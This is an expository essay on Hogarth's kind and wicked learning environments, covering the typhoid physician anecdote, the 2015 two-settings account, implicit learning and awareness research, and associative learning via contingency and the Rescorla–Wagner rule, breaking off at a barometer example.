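# Kind and wicked learning environments: when feedback teaches real patterns and when it teaches spurious ones

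## What makes a learning environment kind or wicked?

The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" learning environments in his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*. A learning environment is kind when the outcomes people see lead them to accurate intuitions, and wicked when those outcomes are missing, biased or misleading. Researchers who study judgment use the distinction to work out when to trust long experience, because someone can practise for decades in a wicked environment and become confident in mistaken intuitions.

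Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked learning environment is a physician at a New York hospital in the early 20th century. Lewis Thomas told the story in his 1983 memoir *The Youngest Science*, and *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells it. The physician was known for diagnosing early typhoid fever. He believed that the tongue's appearance revealed the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before predicting that they would fall ill, and his predictions always came true. But he did not wash his hands, so his examinations spread the disease. Thomas called him "a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary", the cook Mary Mallon, who spread typhoid without falling ill herself.

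This is an anecdote, so it is weak evidence. Thomas was recounting events from decades earlier, and the retellings omit how many patients there were and what happened to those whose tongues the physician didn't feel. They also differ slightly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), the physician already had a hunch about a patient and felt the tongue to confirm it. In either version, he gave his patients the disease he was predicting, and his correct predictions led him to believe he was very good at his job.

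Feedback is information about outcomes that reaches a learner after a judgment or an action. For the physician in the story, it was the news that another patient had come down with typhoid. A cue is an observable feature that someone uses to predict an outcome, like the look of a tongue. Validity is how well the cues predict the outcome in a given environment. If the physician forecast typhoid wherever a tongue looked wrong to him, then the tongue had very high validity in his ward, since those patients did fall ill. But the link was a spurious pattern, which is a regularity that predicts the outcome where someone learned it but fails somewhere else or once somebody acts on it. In this case, the link would have disappeared if the physician had washed his hands with soap.

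An intuition is a judgment that comes to mind without awareness of the cues that produced it. In his 2001 book Hogarth put the stress on ease: people reach an intuition with little apparent effort and little or no conscious deliberation. Much of what feeds intuition comes from implicit learning, which means picking up a regularity without intending to and without being able to state it fully. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, calls it tacit learning and gives the example of frequencies. Nobody sets out to count how many times they have done some everyday thing, and yet people can estimate the number fairly well when asked. (What experiments have found about such learning is a subject of its own.)

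The environment matters so much because this learning is implicit. People can check a cue only if they can name it, so someone who simply feels that a patient is about to get worse has nothing to check. Kahneman and Klein point out that correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, add that people are mostly unaware and uncritical of the conditions in which this learning happens.

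### The first definition: good and bad feedback

Hogarth originally defined kind and wicked environments by the quality of their feedback. As he restated it a year after the book, people receive "timely and veridical feedback" in kind environments but not in wicked ones. Feedback can be absent or misleading, and he warned that some feedback only makes people more confident in false beliefs. He traced the idea to work he published with Hillel Einhorn in 1978, which showed that even in simple tasks, people's own actions can distort the feedback they receive. For instance, someone who takes one course of action usually never finds out what would have happened had they taken the other.

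His standard example compares a meteorologist with an emergency room physician. In a passage that the education writer David Didau quotes, the meteorologist gets "accurate and timely feedback" on her forecasts, while the physician has to decide fast and sees mostly the patient's short-term response. An extract from the 2001 book, which Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* reproduces, explains why the physician's feedback is so limited. Patients with minor complaints go home to their own doctors and those with serious ones go to another ward, so the emergency staff rarely learn what happened to them. The staff also have few chances to experiment.

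The same book contains a checklist for deciding whether to trust a hunch. Hogarth asks readers how often they have made this kind of judgment before and whether they really know their track record. He then asks how clear and prompt the feedback was, whether anything compromised it, such as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and what part luck played.

A learning environment can punish every error and still be kind, provided the punishments give accurate information about the errors. Hogarth used separate terms, lenient and exacting, for how heavily an environment punishes errors. In an emergency room, a condition that responds to antibiotics is lenient, because a rough diagnosis will do, while shortness of breath is exacting, because it can mean something trivial or something fatal. *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991) reports five experiments with a repetitive decision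 task, in which people performed best when the penalties for error were neither very light nor very heavy.

The 2001 definition, though, uses one word for two different problems. The emergency physician lacks information. The typhoid physician had plenty of clear, consistent information, and it was worse than having none. "Poor feedback" describes both problems without explaining either. The definition also leaves open what the feedback has to be good for.

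### The second definition: two settings

In 2015 Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer redefined the distinction. In ordinary statistical inference, a statistician draws a random sample from one population, computes a result, and applies it to that population or to another sample. Hogarth and colleagues argue that this model fits human learning poorly because people nearly always deal with two populations. They gather experience in a learning setting and use it in a target setting, and the two may differ. A learning environment is kind when the two settings match except for random error, and wicked when they differ systematically.

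This makes kindness a relation between two situations, so the same experience can be kind for one question and wicked for another. The paper's running example is a personnel manager who selects job candidates by a test. Her records of past hires may be a fair guide to the next people she hires by the same rule but a poor guide to the applicants she turns away. Hogarth and colleagues call the specific group that an inference is about the reference class. They point out that a manager always has such a group in mind, knowingly or not, and that a different group can call for a different conclusion.

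They sort the possible relations between the settings into six cases, A to F, and illustrate each with the manager. In case A the two settings match perfectly. Test scores and job performance have a correlation of 1.0, so the points for all past and future employees fall on a straight line. In case B the match is approximate because of random error. Scores still correlate with performance, but the points form a cloud around the line. Cases A and B are kind, and the other four are wicked.

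In case C, the learning setting is a subset of the target setting. The manager's experience is filtered because she hired only people who scored above 10. She has never seen how anyone below 10 would have done the job, but she has to decide whether to hire such people too. Survivorship bias is another example, as when people judge the odds of a new business from the businesses that are still around. The filtering doesn't have to be done by the learner. Case C also includes anyone who has to predict beyond the range of past data.

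In case D the target setting is a subset of the learning setting. The local university has lowered its admission standards, so the strongest candidates no longer apply, and the manager has not noticed. The harm depends on what she is predicting. If the test works as it always did, her forecast for a candidate who scores 12 is as good as before. But she will overestimate the pool as a whole, because she will still expect a star or two every year.

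In case E the settings overlap, but systematic factors keep them from matching. The manager gives the people she selects special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which improves their performance. Her records then show high scorers doing very well, but some of that is due to the mentoring. Self-fulfilling prophecies fall under this case, including that of the typhoid physician, who infected the patients he chose. Hogarth and colleagues also use case E for combinations, such as a manager who never sees low scorers and has also missed a change in the applicant pool. E is therefore something of a catch-all, and it probably covers a large share of the situations that matter in practice.

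In Case F, the most extreme, the settings have nothing in common. The manager judges candidates by their appearance, which is unrelated to how they will perform.

The six cases separate problems that the 2001 definition had grouped together as "poor feedback." The emergency physician, who sees only the first hour of an illness, fits case C, and the typhoid physician fits case E. The revision also gives a firmer basis for deciding who is at fault for a bad judgment. Hogarth and colleagues write that if the environment was kind, the error must come from the person, and if it was wicked, the structure of the task can explain it. The old test was simpler, because a learner can at least ask whether feedback came and whether it was clear. To compare the learning setting with the target setting, she has to know something about the target setting, and often she doesn't.

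### Noise and systematic mismatch

The distinction between kind and wicked environments now depends on the type of error, not on how accurate the predictions are. Hogarth and colleagues note that, with enough noise, prediction in case B can be worse than in some wicked environments, including case C. Suppose that a test correlates 0.2 with performance and that the manager has seen a fair sample of everyone who might apply. The test accounts for 4% of the variation in performance (the square of 0.2), so her forecasts will be poor, but her environment is still kind. A second manager has a test that correlates 0.8 with performance, which accounts for 64% of the variation, but she has only seen people above the cut-off. Her environment is wicked, yet she will predict far better than the first manager as long as the relation holds below the cut-off.

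The first environment is kind because nothing in her experience consistently biases her judgments in one direction. She will overrate some candidates and underrate others, and the error that comes from having seen too few cases will shrink as she sees more.

Suppose the true average performance of new employees is 50 points, and a manager estimates it from supervisors' ratings, which scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 20. If the ratings are honest, the expected squared error of her estimate after *n* ratings is 20²/*n*, which is 16 after 25 ratings and 0.16 after 2,500. If supervisors add ten points to every rating out of politeness, the expected squared error becomes 10² + 20²/*n*, which is 116 after 25 ratings and 100.16 after 2,500. A hundredfold increase in ratings removes nearly all of the random error but none of the error caused by politeness, so the manager becomes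 much more confident in her mistaken belief that the average is around 60.

Hogarth and colleagues put this more cautiously. They say that sample size matters, particularly when samples are small, but that mismatches often have both random and systematic causes, in which case larger samples "might not help". Even in the kind environment, the first manager will learn from more cases only how weak her test is, with greater precision. More cases won't make the test stronger or reduce the scatter of individual candidates around the average.

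The paper notes that statisticians and machine-learning researchers know a version of this problem and test their results on data from outside the sample. But people usually assume that the two settings match and apply what they learned directly to the target setting. Hogarth and colleagues find this understandable, because the assumption takes little mental effort and many inferences only have to get the direction right. Even a person who knows that something is missing has no agreed way to correct for it, and they say that how one should correct for it is also unclear from a normative standpoint.

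### Where delay belongs

Many readers know the two terms from David Epstein's book *Range*, an argument against early specialisation. Epstein treats delayed feedback as one of the chief signs of a wicked environment. In a passage quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that feedback in wicked domains is "often delayed, inaccurate, or both". He used nearly the same words in an interview with the education magazine Tes, where he named golf and chess as the kindest environments imaginable.

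He had good reason for this. Hogarth's early definition included "timely", and the 2001 checklist includes how immediate the feedback was. But the 2015 version has no separate case for delay. Its six cases are defined by which information appears in each setting, regardless of when it appears. Even when Hogarth and colleagues summarise the older definition, they describe kind feedback as "accurate and plentiful" and leave out "timely".

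Delay alone does not seem to make a learning environment wicked. A lender who learns after five years which borrowers repaid, and who gets the full list, has late feedback but no mismatch. Delay does harm indirectly. The learner may change jobs before the outcome arrives and never see it, which is case C. Conditions may also change in the meantime, making the lesson out of date. Hogarth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not treat changing environments explicitly. They suspect that most are case E, but they would call one kind if the learner can pick up the pattern of change itself, as people do with the seasons. A long wait also makes it hard to connect an outcome with whatever prompted the judgment, especially for someone who learns implicitly and keeps no notes. These are serious obstacles to learning, but they are different from being misled. A learner who judges an environment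 by the speed of its feedback would mistake the typhoid physician's for a kind one, because his patients fell ill soon enough for him to take credit for his diagnoses.

### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar account. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Klein had largely studied experts with reliable intuition, such as commanders of firefighting crews. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In their view, an intuition counts as skilled only if the environment provides adequately valid cues and the person has had an opportunity to learn them.

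The cues must exist, but the expert need not be able to name them. A small child uses valid cues to tell dogs from cats but could not list any of them. Validity also does not require certainty. Kahneman and Klein class poker and bridge as high-validity games, even though a good player often loses a hand, because skill steadily improves the bets. In the terms of the 2015 paper, poker is a clear instance of case B. The second condition covers prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Delay fits more naturally under this condition than under the kind–wicked distinction, since slow feedback reduces a person's opportunity to learn without necessarily misleading them.

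Kahneman and Klein also distinguish two kinds of environment in which experience doesn't build skill. In the first, there is nothing to learn. Their examples are predicting the future price of individual stocks and making long-term political forecasts. If public information could predict a stock's price, they argue, the price would already reflect it. Some people in these zero-validity environments still become confident, because they get lucky and mistake the luck for skill. The second kind has regularities, but they are misleading. Kahneman and Klein call these environments "wicked", a term they take from Hogarth, and their example is again the typhoid physician.

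Better feedback would have helped the typhoid physician, because early diagnosis was a real skill he could have learned. But if Kahneman and Klein are right about stocks, someone guessing stock prices could learn from better feedback only that there is no skill to acquire.

The two-settings account handles this less well. If the correlation between test and performance in case B falls to zero, the past still resembles the future because both are pure noise, so the environment still counts as kind even though the test is useless. Yet the plot is now a cloud of points with no slope, just as in case F, where appearance has no relation to performance and the environment is wicked. Hogarth and colleagues don't distinguish between the two. Kahneman and Klein's division is clearer here, and it is sensible to ask both whether there is anything to learn and whether the learner's experience is a fair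 sample of it.

Separating the validity of cues from the conditions for learning them also clears up a common confusion about whole fields. Commoncog, a business publication, says it first took kindness to be a fixed property of a domain, based on Kahneman and Klein's paper, but learned from *Educating Intuition* that Hogarth meant the structure in which a person learns. Medicine, for example, has many valid cues, but an emergency room doctor can still be badly placed to learn them. Commoncog also suggests that practices such as keeping a decision journal make stock picking somewhat less wicked. A journal can give an investor an accurate record, but it cannot create valid cues in a market that has none.

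### Necessary, and not sufficient

Hogarth and colleagues call a kind environment a necessary condition for accurate intuitive judgment. The claim holds if it is about reliability, because only a match between the settings gives a person grounds to expect that what she learned will carry over without a systematic error. But they also remark that prediction can be better in case C than in case B, and if a wicked environment can yield better forecasts than a kind one, kindness can't be necessary for any particular level of accuracy. A learner can also be right by luck, or because the mismatch is too slight to affect the decision.

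A kind environment does not guarantee good judgment. People can still attend to irrelevant information, or combine the right information by the wrong rule, such as adding two quantities they should multiply. They may also practise too little. Kahneman and Klein observe that talent matters too, since every normal child learns to tell a cat from a dog but most devoted chess players never become grandmasters. Some wrong intuitions also have little to do with the feedback a person has received. When people hear that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. In research that Kahneman and Klein cite, around half of the students at the top American universities and about 90% at less selective ones gave the wrong answer, though a few seconds of arithmetic would have corrected it.

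## What do people learn without noticing that they learn it?

Hogarth's account of intuition rests on the claim that people learn implicitly. Psychologists have tested this claim since 1967, when Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning". His work grew out of a puzzle about language. As *Implicit learning 50 years on* explains, the grammars that seemed necessary to account for language looked too complex for a newborn to learn. One approach was to assume that people are born with a universal grammar. Reber instead made up simplified grammars and studied what people learned from them in a laboratory.

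### Letter strings from a hidden grammar

An artificial grammar is a set of rules about which letters can follow which. The small one below is invented for illustration but works the same way as Reber's. Every string starts at point 1, and each letter leads to another point until the string ends.

| At point | Possible next letters |
|---|---|
| 1 | T (go to 2) or V (go to 3) |
| 2 | P (stay at 2) or S (go to 4) |
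| 3 | X (stay at 3) or S (go to 4) |
| 4 | X (go to 3) or V (end) |

TPPSV is grammatical because T leads to point 2, both Ps stay there, S leads to point 4, and V ends the string. TPVSV is ungrammatical because V cannot follow P.

In the traditional procedure (Karpicke and Pisoni, 2004), participants first memorise strings from the grammar. The experimenter reveals only afterwards that a complex system of rules produced them, without saying what the rules are. The participants then judge whether new strings follow the rules, without getting feedback. They typically classify about 70% correctly, when half of the strings are grammatical and guessing should give 50%. *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning* sets out critics' objection that 50% may be the wrong baseline, because the grammatical strings might look more grammatical even to someone who has studied nothing.

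Reber concluded that people unconsciously abstract the rules of the grammar. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, offered the simpler explanation that people learn which pairs of letters go together. In their first experiment, some participants studied whole strings and others studied only a list of the letter pairs in those strings. A list of pairs doesn't show how a whole string fits together, yet the two groups' judgments did not differ. In another experiment, people's ability to recognise pairs was enough to account for their performance on a standard grammar test. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, likewise found that how people assessed isolated parts of strings could explain their classifications.

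Perruchet and Pacteau also tested strings made only of letter pairs that occur in grammatical strings, but with some pairs in the wrong place. In the grammar above, V can only be the first or last letter, so TSVXSV breaks the rules by also having a V in the middle. People were extremely poor at recognizing such strings as ungrammatical, though still better than chance.

Letter pairs were a valid cue as long as ungrammatical strings tended to contain forbidden pairs, but they became nearly useless once the experimenters wrote ungrammatical strings without any. The pattern participants had learned was true of the strings they studied, but it became spurious when the test strings changed. They got no feedback during the test, so they had no indication that the pattern no longer helped.

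This learning doesn't seem to require a good memory of the strings. In *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia* (1992), 13 amnesic patients classified new strings as well as 14 control subjects did, but they were worse at recognising the strings they had studied.

### Forecasting the weather from cards

In artificial grammar experiments, people learn from examples alone. Knowlton, Squire and Gluck (1994), in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, studied a task in which people learn from feedback. In its best-known form, the weather prediction task, a participant sees one, two or three cards from a set of four, which makes 14 possible combinations. She predicts rain or sunshine and then finds out which it was. The cards are only loosely related to the weather. In the version that *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* describes, one card goes with rain 75% of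 the time and another goes with sunshine 75% of the time. The other two favour one outcome only 57% of the time.

By the 2015 definition, this is a kind but noisy learning environment. The feedback is complete, accurate and immediate, and every trial follows the same probabilities, but even the best possible forecaster would often be wrong. Knowlton and colleagues' participants improved gradually from 50% correct to about 65%.

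Amnesic patients learned at the same rate as control subjects for roughly the first 50 trials, then the controls pulled ahead. Knowlton and colleagues suggest that remembering a particular trial helps little early on, because the same cards can be followed by rain one time and sunshine the next. Information that builds up slowly over many trials is more useful. Conscious memory seems to contribute only with longer training. But Hopkins (2004) found an early and lasting deficit in patients whose amnesia followed hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. These patients also relied more than controls on simple strategies, so it isn't safe to say that amnesia leaves this kind of learning intact.

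Healthy people use simple strategies too. *Generalized lessons about sequence learning* reviews work by Gluck, Shohamy and Myers, who found that 80–90% of participants at first learned what each card meant when it appeared alone and guessed when several appeared together. A person could easily put that strategy into words. *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization* reviews experiments in which participants rated how much they relied on each card and correctly gave the stronger cards more weight. Much of what they learned may therefore have been conscious.

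Li, Fu and colleagues (2016), in *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems*, compared the usual task with a version in which people see the cards and the weather together and don't have to predict anything. Cutting the training time from seven seconds to three reduced what both groups could explicitly report, but only the people who didn't make predictions became less accurate. This suggests that people who learn by predicting and being corrected, as most professionals do on the job, depend less on knowledge they can state.

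### Reaction times, hunches and explicit knowledge

In the serial reaction time task, which Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer introduced in 1987, participants press a matching key as quickly as possible each time a target appears at one of several positions on a screen. Unknown to the participants, the positions sometimes follow a repeating sequence. People speed up more on the sequence than on random targets, and experimenters use this difference to measure learning because fatigue and general practice should affect both.

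If the participant expects the next target on the left and it appears on the right, she sees her mistake at once, so the task constantly gives her accurate feedback about the sequence even though nobody grades her knowledge of it. She can learn the sequence without intending to, but she still has to pay attention. Nissen and Bullemer found that learning almost disappeared when people also had to count low-pitched tones, although later researchers found that people can still learn some sequences despite this distraction.

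Hogarth's account also requires that this kind of learning can lead to a hunch. That idea had surprisingly little experimental support when Weinberger and Green (2022) tested it with a modified reaction time task in *Dynamic development of intuitions and explicit knowledge during implicit learning*. They analysed data from 121 people who took part online. Participants first responded to four blocks of 100 targets, two patterned and two random, without being told about patterns. The researchers then told them that some blocks would contain a pattern and gave them ten more blocks of 105 targets. Participants could stop a block at any time to report an intuition, meaning a sense that there was or wasn't a pattern without being sure why, or explicit knowledge, meaning that they clearly knew whether there was one.

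On average, people reported intuitions at about the 65th target and explicit knowledge at about the 87th. They might have reported intuitions first only because they assumed intuitions should come first, so Weinberger and Green ran a second sample of 42 people and initially told each of them about only one type of report. Those told only about intuitions responded at around the 50th target, and those told only about explicit knowledge responded at around the 68th.

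Participants' reaction times differed between patterned and random blocks before anyone reported an intuition or explicit knowledge of the pattern. Their intuitions were only modestly accurate. On a scale where a correct report scored 1, a wrong one −1 and no report 0, intuitions averaged 0.24 and explicit knowledge 0.21. People whose intuitions came earlier were better at reproducing the pattern afterwards.

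The results do not show that the early learning produced the intuitions. People who learned the sequences better, as measured by reaction time, did not have more accurate intuitions. Weinberger and Green suggest that an intuition might be partial explicit knowledge that develops alongside implicit learning. They also note that their instructions encouraged people to search for patterns, which may have disrupted the learning. Their main test for a link between learning and intuition gave little evidence either way, since the data were only 1.14 times as likely without a link as with one. Implicit learning therefore came before intuition, as in Hogarth's account, but there is little direct evidence that one causes the other.

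### A bias that could feed itself

In all of these tasks, people learn real patterns. The psychologist Pawel Lewicki and his colleagues claimed in the 1980s and early 1990s that people can also strengthen a learned association without further evidence. In the first step, which they called hidden covariation detection, a person unconsciously learns that two features go together, such as a hairstyle and a kind personality. She then interprets ambiguous people in line with that link and unconsciously counts each interpretation as further evidence for it. Lewicki and his colleagues reported experiments in which such biases kept growing after the supporting evidence had stopped.

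The effect could be strong. Suppose a woman has met 20 people whose kindness was easy to judge, and 12 of them fitted the link between hair and personality. She then meets 80 people whose behaviour could be read either way. If she counts all 80 as fitting, the share of matches she has seen appears to rise from 60% to 92%, though she has learned nothing new about hair or kindness.

If people really do this, missing feedback is much worse than Hogarth's definitions imply. Without feedback, a mistaken belief would normally stay as it was, but a self-reinforcing bias would keep strengthening it, even after the person had left the wicked environment where she learned it. Kind environments would be less safe too. In a fair sample, errors due to chance shrink as cases accumulate, but someone who started with an unlucky run could interpret every later ambiguous case to match it, and only clear outcomes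 would correct her.

The evidence for this is poor. In 1997 Hendrickx and colleagues reported a series of failed attempts to replicate hidden covariation detection. Lewicki and colleagues replied the same year that the phenomenon was real and widespread. *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* mentions that people in a 1988 experiment by Lewicki's group may simply have been responding to how often particular events occurred. Failed replications can't prove that an effect never happens, but they leave little reason to build a theory of intuition on it. People can still interpret ambiguous evidence to suit a belief they consciously hold, whether or not Lewicki is right.

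### How unaware are the learners?

The dispute over Lewicki's work was part of a larger one about whether any of this learning is unconscious. In 1994 David Shanks and Mark St. John reviewed the evidence from several types of experiment and concluded that "unconscious learning has not been satisfactorily established in any of these areas" (quoted in Neuroskeptic, 2015, *Evidence for "Unconscious Learning" Questioned*).

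Shanks and St. John objected that researchers often ask about the wrong thing. A participant who classifies strings by their letter pairs will fail a question about the rules of the grammar, because she never learned them, but she may still be aware of the pairs. They also argued that a test of awareness has to be as sensitive as the test of learning. Otherwise the same knowledge could show up in the learning test but not in the awareness test.

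*Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) examines this second problem in contextual cuing, a popular task in which people search for a letter T among many Ls. Some arrangements repeat during the experiment, and people gradually find the T faster in those than in new ones. At the end, the experimenter usually shows them old and new arrangements and asks which they have seen before. If they do no better than chance, researchers usually conclude that the learning was unconscious.

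But a result that is statistically indistinguishable from chance can also come from a test that is too weak. Vadillo and colleagues collected 181 awareness tests from 73 studies, and 78.5% of the tests found no significant awareness. The other 21.5% did, whereas only about 5% should have by chance if nobody had been aware of anything. Across the 96 tests with enough data, the average effect was small but clearly above zero, at 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37). When they removed every test that was significant by itself, the rest still averaged 0.16.

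The tests had a median of only 16 participants. A study that small has about a 21% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. It would need 84 participants to have an 80% chance with the usual two-sided test. The number of questions also matters. Vadillo and colleagues cite an experiment in which awareness was not significant over 24 trials but became significant over 96.

Some researchers had tried to avoid the problem by looking only at participants who scored at or below chance on the awareness test. Those participants still found the T faster in repeated arrangements. Vadillo and colleagues simulated 1,000 participants to show why this proves little. Each simulated participant had a single memory that determined both the speed-up and the awareness score, with separate random error in each. The simulation contained no unconscious knowledge, and some participants scored at or below chance on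 awareness only because of random error. Their average speed-up was still about 70 milliseconds, compared with 100 for the whole group.

Vadillo and colleagues conclude that the learning in these experiments was conscious, which goes further than their figures support. Most of the individual results they could reanalyse favoured no awareness, though never strongly, while some strongly favoured awareness. An average above zero also doesn't mean that every participant knew what she had learned. In another of their simulations, simulated participants who recognised only two of the 12 repeated arrangements and guessed the rest produced an effect of 0.44, larger than the real average. Vadillo and colleagues point out that the speed-up also seems to come from only a few arrangements, so the same few memories could explain both results. But a person might recognise an arrangement because it looks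 vaguely familiar, without realising that it indicated where the T was. Neuroskeptic is more cautious, saying that the analysis raises the possibility that the learning is conscious but doesn't settle it.

Ben Colagiuri and Evan Livesey made the main reply in 2016, when they tested much larger samples and defended contextual cuing as non-conscious learning. Defenders of that view often point out that people who are more aware don't show a larger speed-up. This argument has a similar weakness to the one about chance scores, since a noisy awareness test would hide a real relationship. In one small study that Vadillo and colleagues reanalysed, the correlation between awareness and speed-up was 0.42 and not significant, but the data were compatible with correlations from −0.14 to 0.77.

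More recent work has tended to find some awareness. *Global Repetition Influences Contextual Cueing* pooled the recognition answers of 83 people, who said they had seen 58.4% of the old arrangements and 50.3% of the new ones, a difference just short of significance. In a related task, targets appear more often in one part of the screen. *Is probabilistic cuing of visual search an inflexible attentional habit?* reports that people know where these targets usually appear, according to larger studies and meta-analyses, although researchers used to think this learning was unconscious.

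Researchers who defend unconscious learning have also had to correct their own evidence. In a 2012 experiment, a coloured square appeared before each target, and two of the colours correctly predicted the target's side 80% of the time. People responded faster when the target appeared on the predicted side, though they couldn't pick out the predictive colours. Yeates, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Implicit Learning*, then found a flaw in their own experiment. They had not allowed any colour to appear twice in a row, which made the targets switch sides more often than chance would. Because of this spurious pattern, participants who expected a switch would have produced the same result without learning anything about the colours. When the researchers removed the flaw and trained people for longer, they found the effect again, but conceded that it was less robust than they had first claimed.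 The first of the new experiments had 16 participants, the same number as the median test in the contextual cuing review, so it is weak evidence that people were unaware of what they had learned.

People are therefore probably at least partly aware of much of what they learn in these tasks, and no experiment here firmly establishes that they can learn a pattern without any awareness of it. Hogarth's argument requires only that people learn regularities they weren't looking for and can't fully justify them, and the experiments support both. Participants who memorise letter strings aren't looking for rules, and those who press keys as fast as they can aren't trying to learn a sequence. When people do notice something, it is often only a fragment, such as a familiar pair of letters or a card that usually means rain.

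People can also be aware of a cue without knowing why it works. The typhoid physician knew that he was judging patients by their tongues, but he did not know why those patients fell ill.

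## Can a learner of associations tell a cause from a correlate?

In the typhoid physician's ward, the look of a patient's tongue was a correlate, a cue that varies with an outcome without causing it. Many psychologists have modelled learning from experience as forming associations, or links between things that occur together. Each link has only a strength, so a learner of this kind can store how strongly the look of the tongue goes with typhoid but not why. Such a learner can still tell some causes from some correlates, and we can calculate when.

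### Contingency

The contingency between a cue and an outcome is the difference between how often the outcome occurs with the cue and how often it occurs without it:

ΔP = P(outcome | cue) − P(outcome | no cue)

P(outcome | cue) is the share of cases with the cue in which the outcome occurred. ΔP is 1 if the outcome always occurs with the cue and never without it, 0 if it is equally common with and without the cue, and negative if it is rarer with the cue.

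Suppose a woman keeps a record of 100 evenings to find out what gives her headaches. Red wine causes them and cheese doesn't, but she usually has the two together.

| What she had | Evenings | Headaches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine and cheese | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Wine only | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Cheese only | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Neither | 40 | 8 | 20% |

She had a headache on 30 of the 50 evenings with wine (60%) and on 10 of the 50 without it (20%), so ΔP for wine is 0.4. She had one on 26 of the 50 evenings with cheese (52%) and on 14 of the 50 without it (28%), so ΔP for cheese is 0.24. If drinking wine makes her want cheese, then wine is a confounder, a third factor that influences both a cue and an outcome and so makes them vary together.

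She can resolve this by looking separately at the evenings with wine and the evenings without it. In each group, headaches were equally common with and without cheese, so ΔP for cheese is zero once she holds wine constant.

People seem to make comparisons of this kind. Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, discusses an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which participants judged the effect of camouflaging a tank while a plane served as a rival cause. Camouflage had an overall ΔP of 0.5 in both of the conditions she compares, but in the trials without the plane its ΔP was 0.50 in one condition and 0.21 in the other. Participants rated camouflage as more causal in the first condition. If they had relied on the overall ΔP, they would have rated it the same in both.

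But the woman can make the comparison only because she sometimes had wine without cheese and cheese without wine. If she had always had both or neither, the two middle rows of her table would be empty. Wine and cheese would then have the same ΔP, and she could not use her record to tell them apart.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

ΔP summarises a finished record, whereas people and animals learn case by case. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known rule for how they do this in 1972. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes the findings behind it. In the 1960s Leon Kamin showed that once an animal has learned to expect an event after a light, it learns little about a tone later added to the light. Psychologists call this blocking. Kamin proposed that animals learn from an event only to the extent that it surprises them, and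 in this case the light had already led the animal to expect the event.

Rescorla and Wagner turned surprise into a quantity. After each case, the strength V of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, which represents how strongly the learner expected the outcome. λ is usually 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. The difference between λ and ΣV is the surprise. α depends on how noticeable the cue is, β depends on the outcome, and together they set the speed of learning. Cues that were absent keep their strength.

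In one example, a cause A and a correlate B both start at zero strength, and αβ is 0.2. If A appears alone with the outcome, its strength rises to 0.2, then to 0.36 and 0.49, and reaches about 0.99 after 20 cases. When B then joins A, the learner already expects the outcome and has almost nothing left to learn, so B's strength never reaches 0.01 and she has separated the cause from the correlate.

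The same arithmetic misleads her if she learns about B first. This can easily happen if she doesn't notice A, as when the woman's headaches followed dishes with cheese and she did not know there was wine in the sauce. B climbs to nearly 1. When she later starts to notice A, the outcome no longer surprises her, so A gains almost nothing. The rule gives the credit to whichever cue she learned first, whether or not it is the cause.

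If A and B are equally noticeable and always appear together from the start, each gains 0.2 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, and both end up at 0.5. If the correlate were four times as noticeable as the cause, it would end up at 0.8 and the cause at 0.2. Psychologists call this effect overshadowing, and Kamin studied it too.

Suppose that both cues are at 0.5 and B appears alone, without the outcome. The learner expected 0.5 and got 0, so B drops to 0.4. A was absent, so it stays at 0.5. The next time they appear together with the outcome, the total is 0.9 and each gains 0.02, which puts A at 0.52 and B at 0.42. If the two kinds of case keep alternating, B keeps losing more than it regains until A is close to 1 and B is close to 0.

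| Experience | Final strength of cause A | Final strength of correlate B |
|---|---|---|
| A with the outcome, then A and B with the outcome | about 1 | about 0 |
| B with the outcome, then A and B with the outcome | about 0 | about 1 |
| A and B always together with the outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B with the outcome, B alone without it | about 1 | about 0 |

The learner uses the same rule in every row, and the difference lies entirely in what she happened to see, and in what order.

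Cheng showed that in many experimental designs, the rule settles in the long run on ΔP for each cue with the other cues held constant. It also does this for the wine and cheese record, provided the learner treats the evening itself as a cue that is always present. Over enough evenings like these, the strengths settle around 0.2 for the evening, 0.4 for wine and 0 for cheese. A learner who knows no statistics, and may not even be trying to learn, therefore corrects for a confounder. However, this works only for confounders that she perceives and that sometimes occur apart from the cue.

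Competition between cues can also cause mistakes. Siegel and Allan describe a 1988 experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower in which people diagnosed invented patients with a common or a rare disease. Patients with one particular symptom were equally likely to have either disease, but participants chose the rare one more often. A simple neural network that learned by an equivalent of the Rescorla–Wagner rule made the same mistake. (Engineers know this equivalent as the delta rule.)

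### The barometer and the storm

Suppose someone who knows nothing about air pressure watches a barometer for 100 days. It reads low on 20 days, and a storm follows on 16 of them. Storms also come on 8 of the other 80 days. ΔP, the difference between the two storm rates, is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the Rescorla–Wagner rule will give the barometer a strength of about 0.7.

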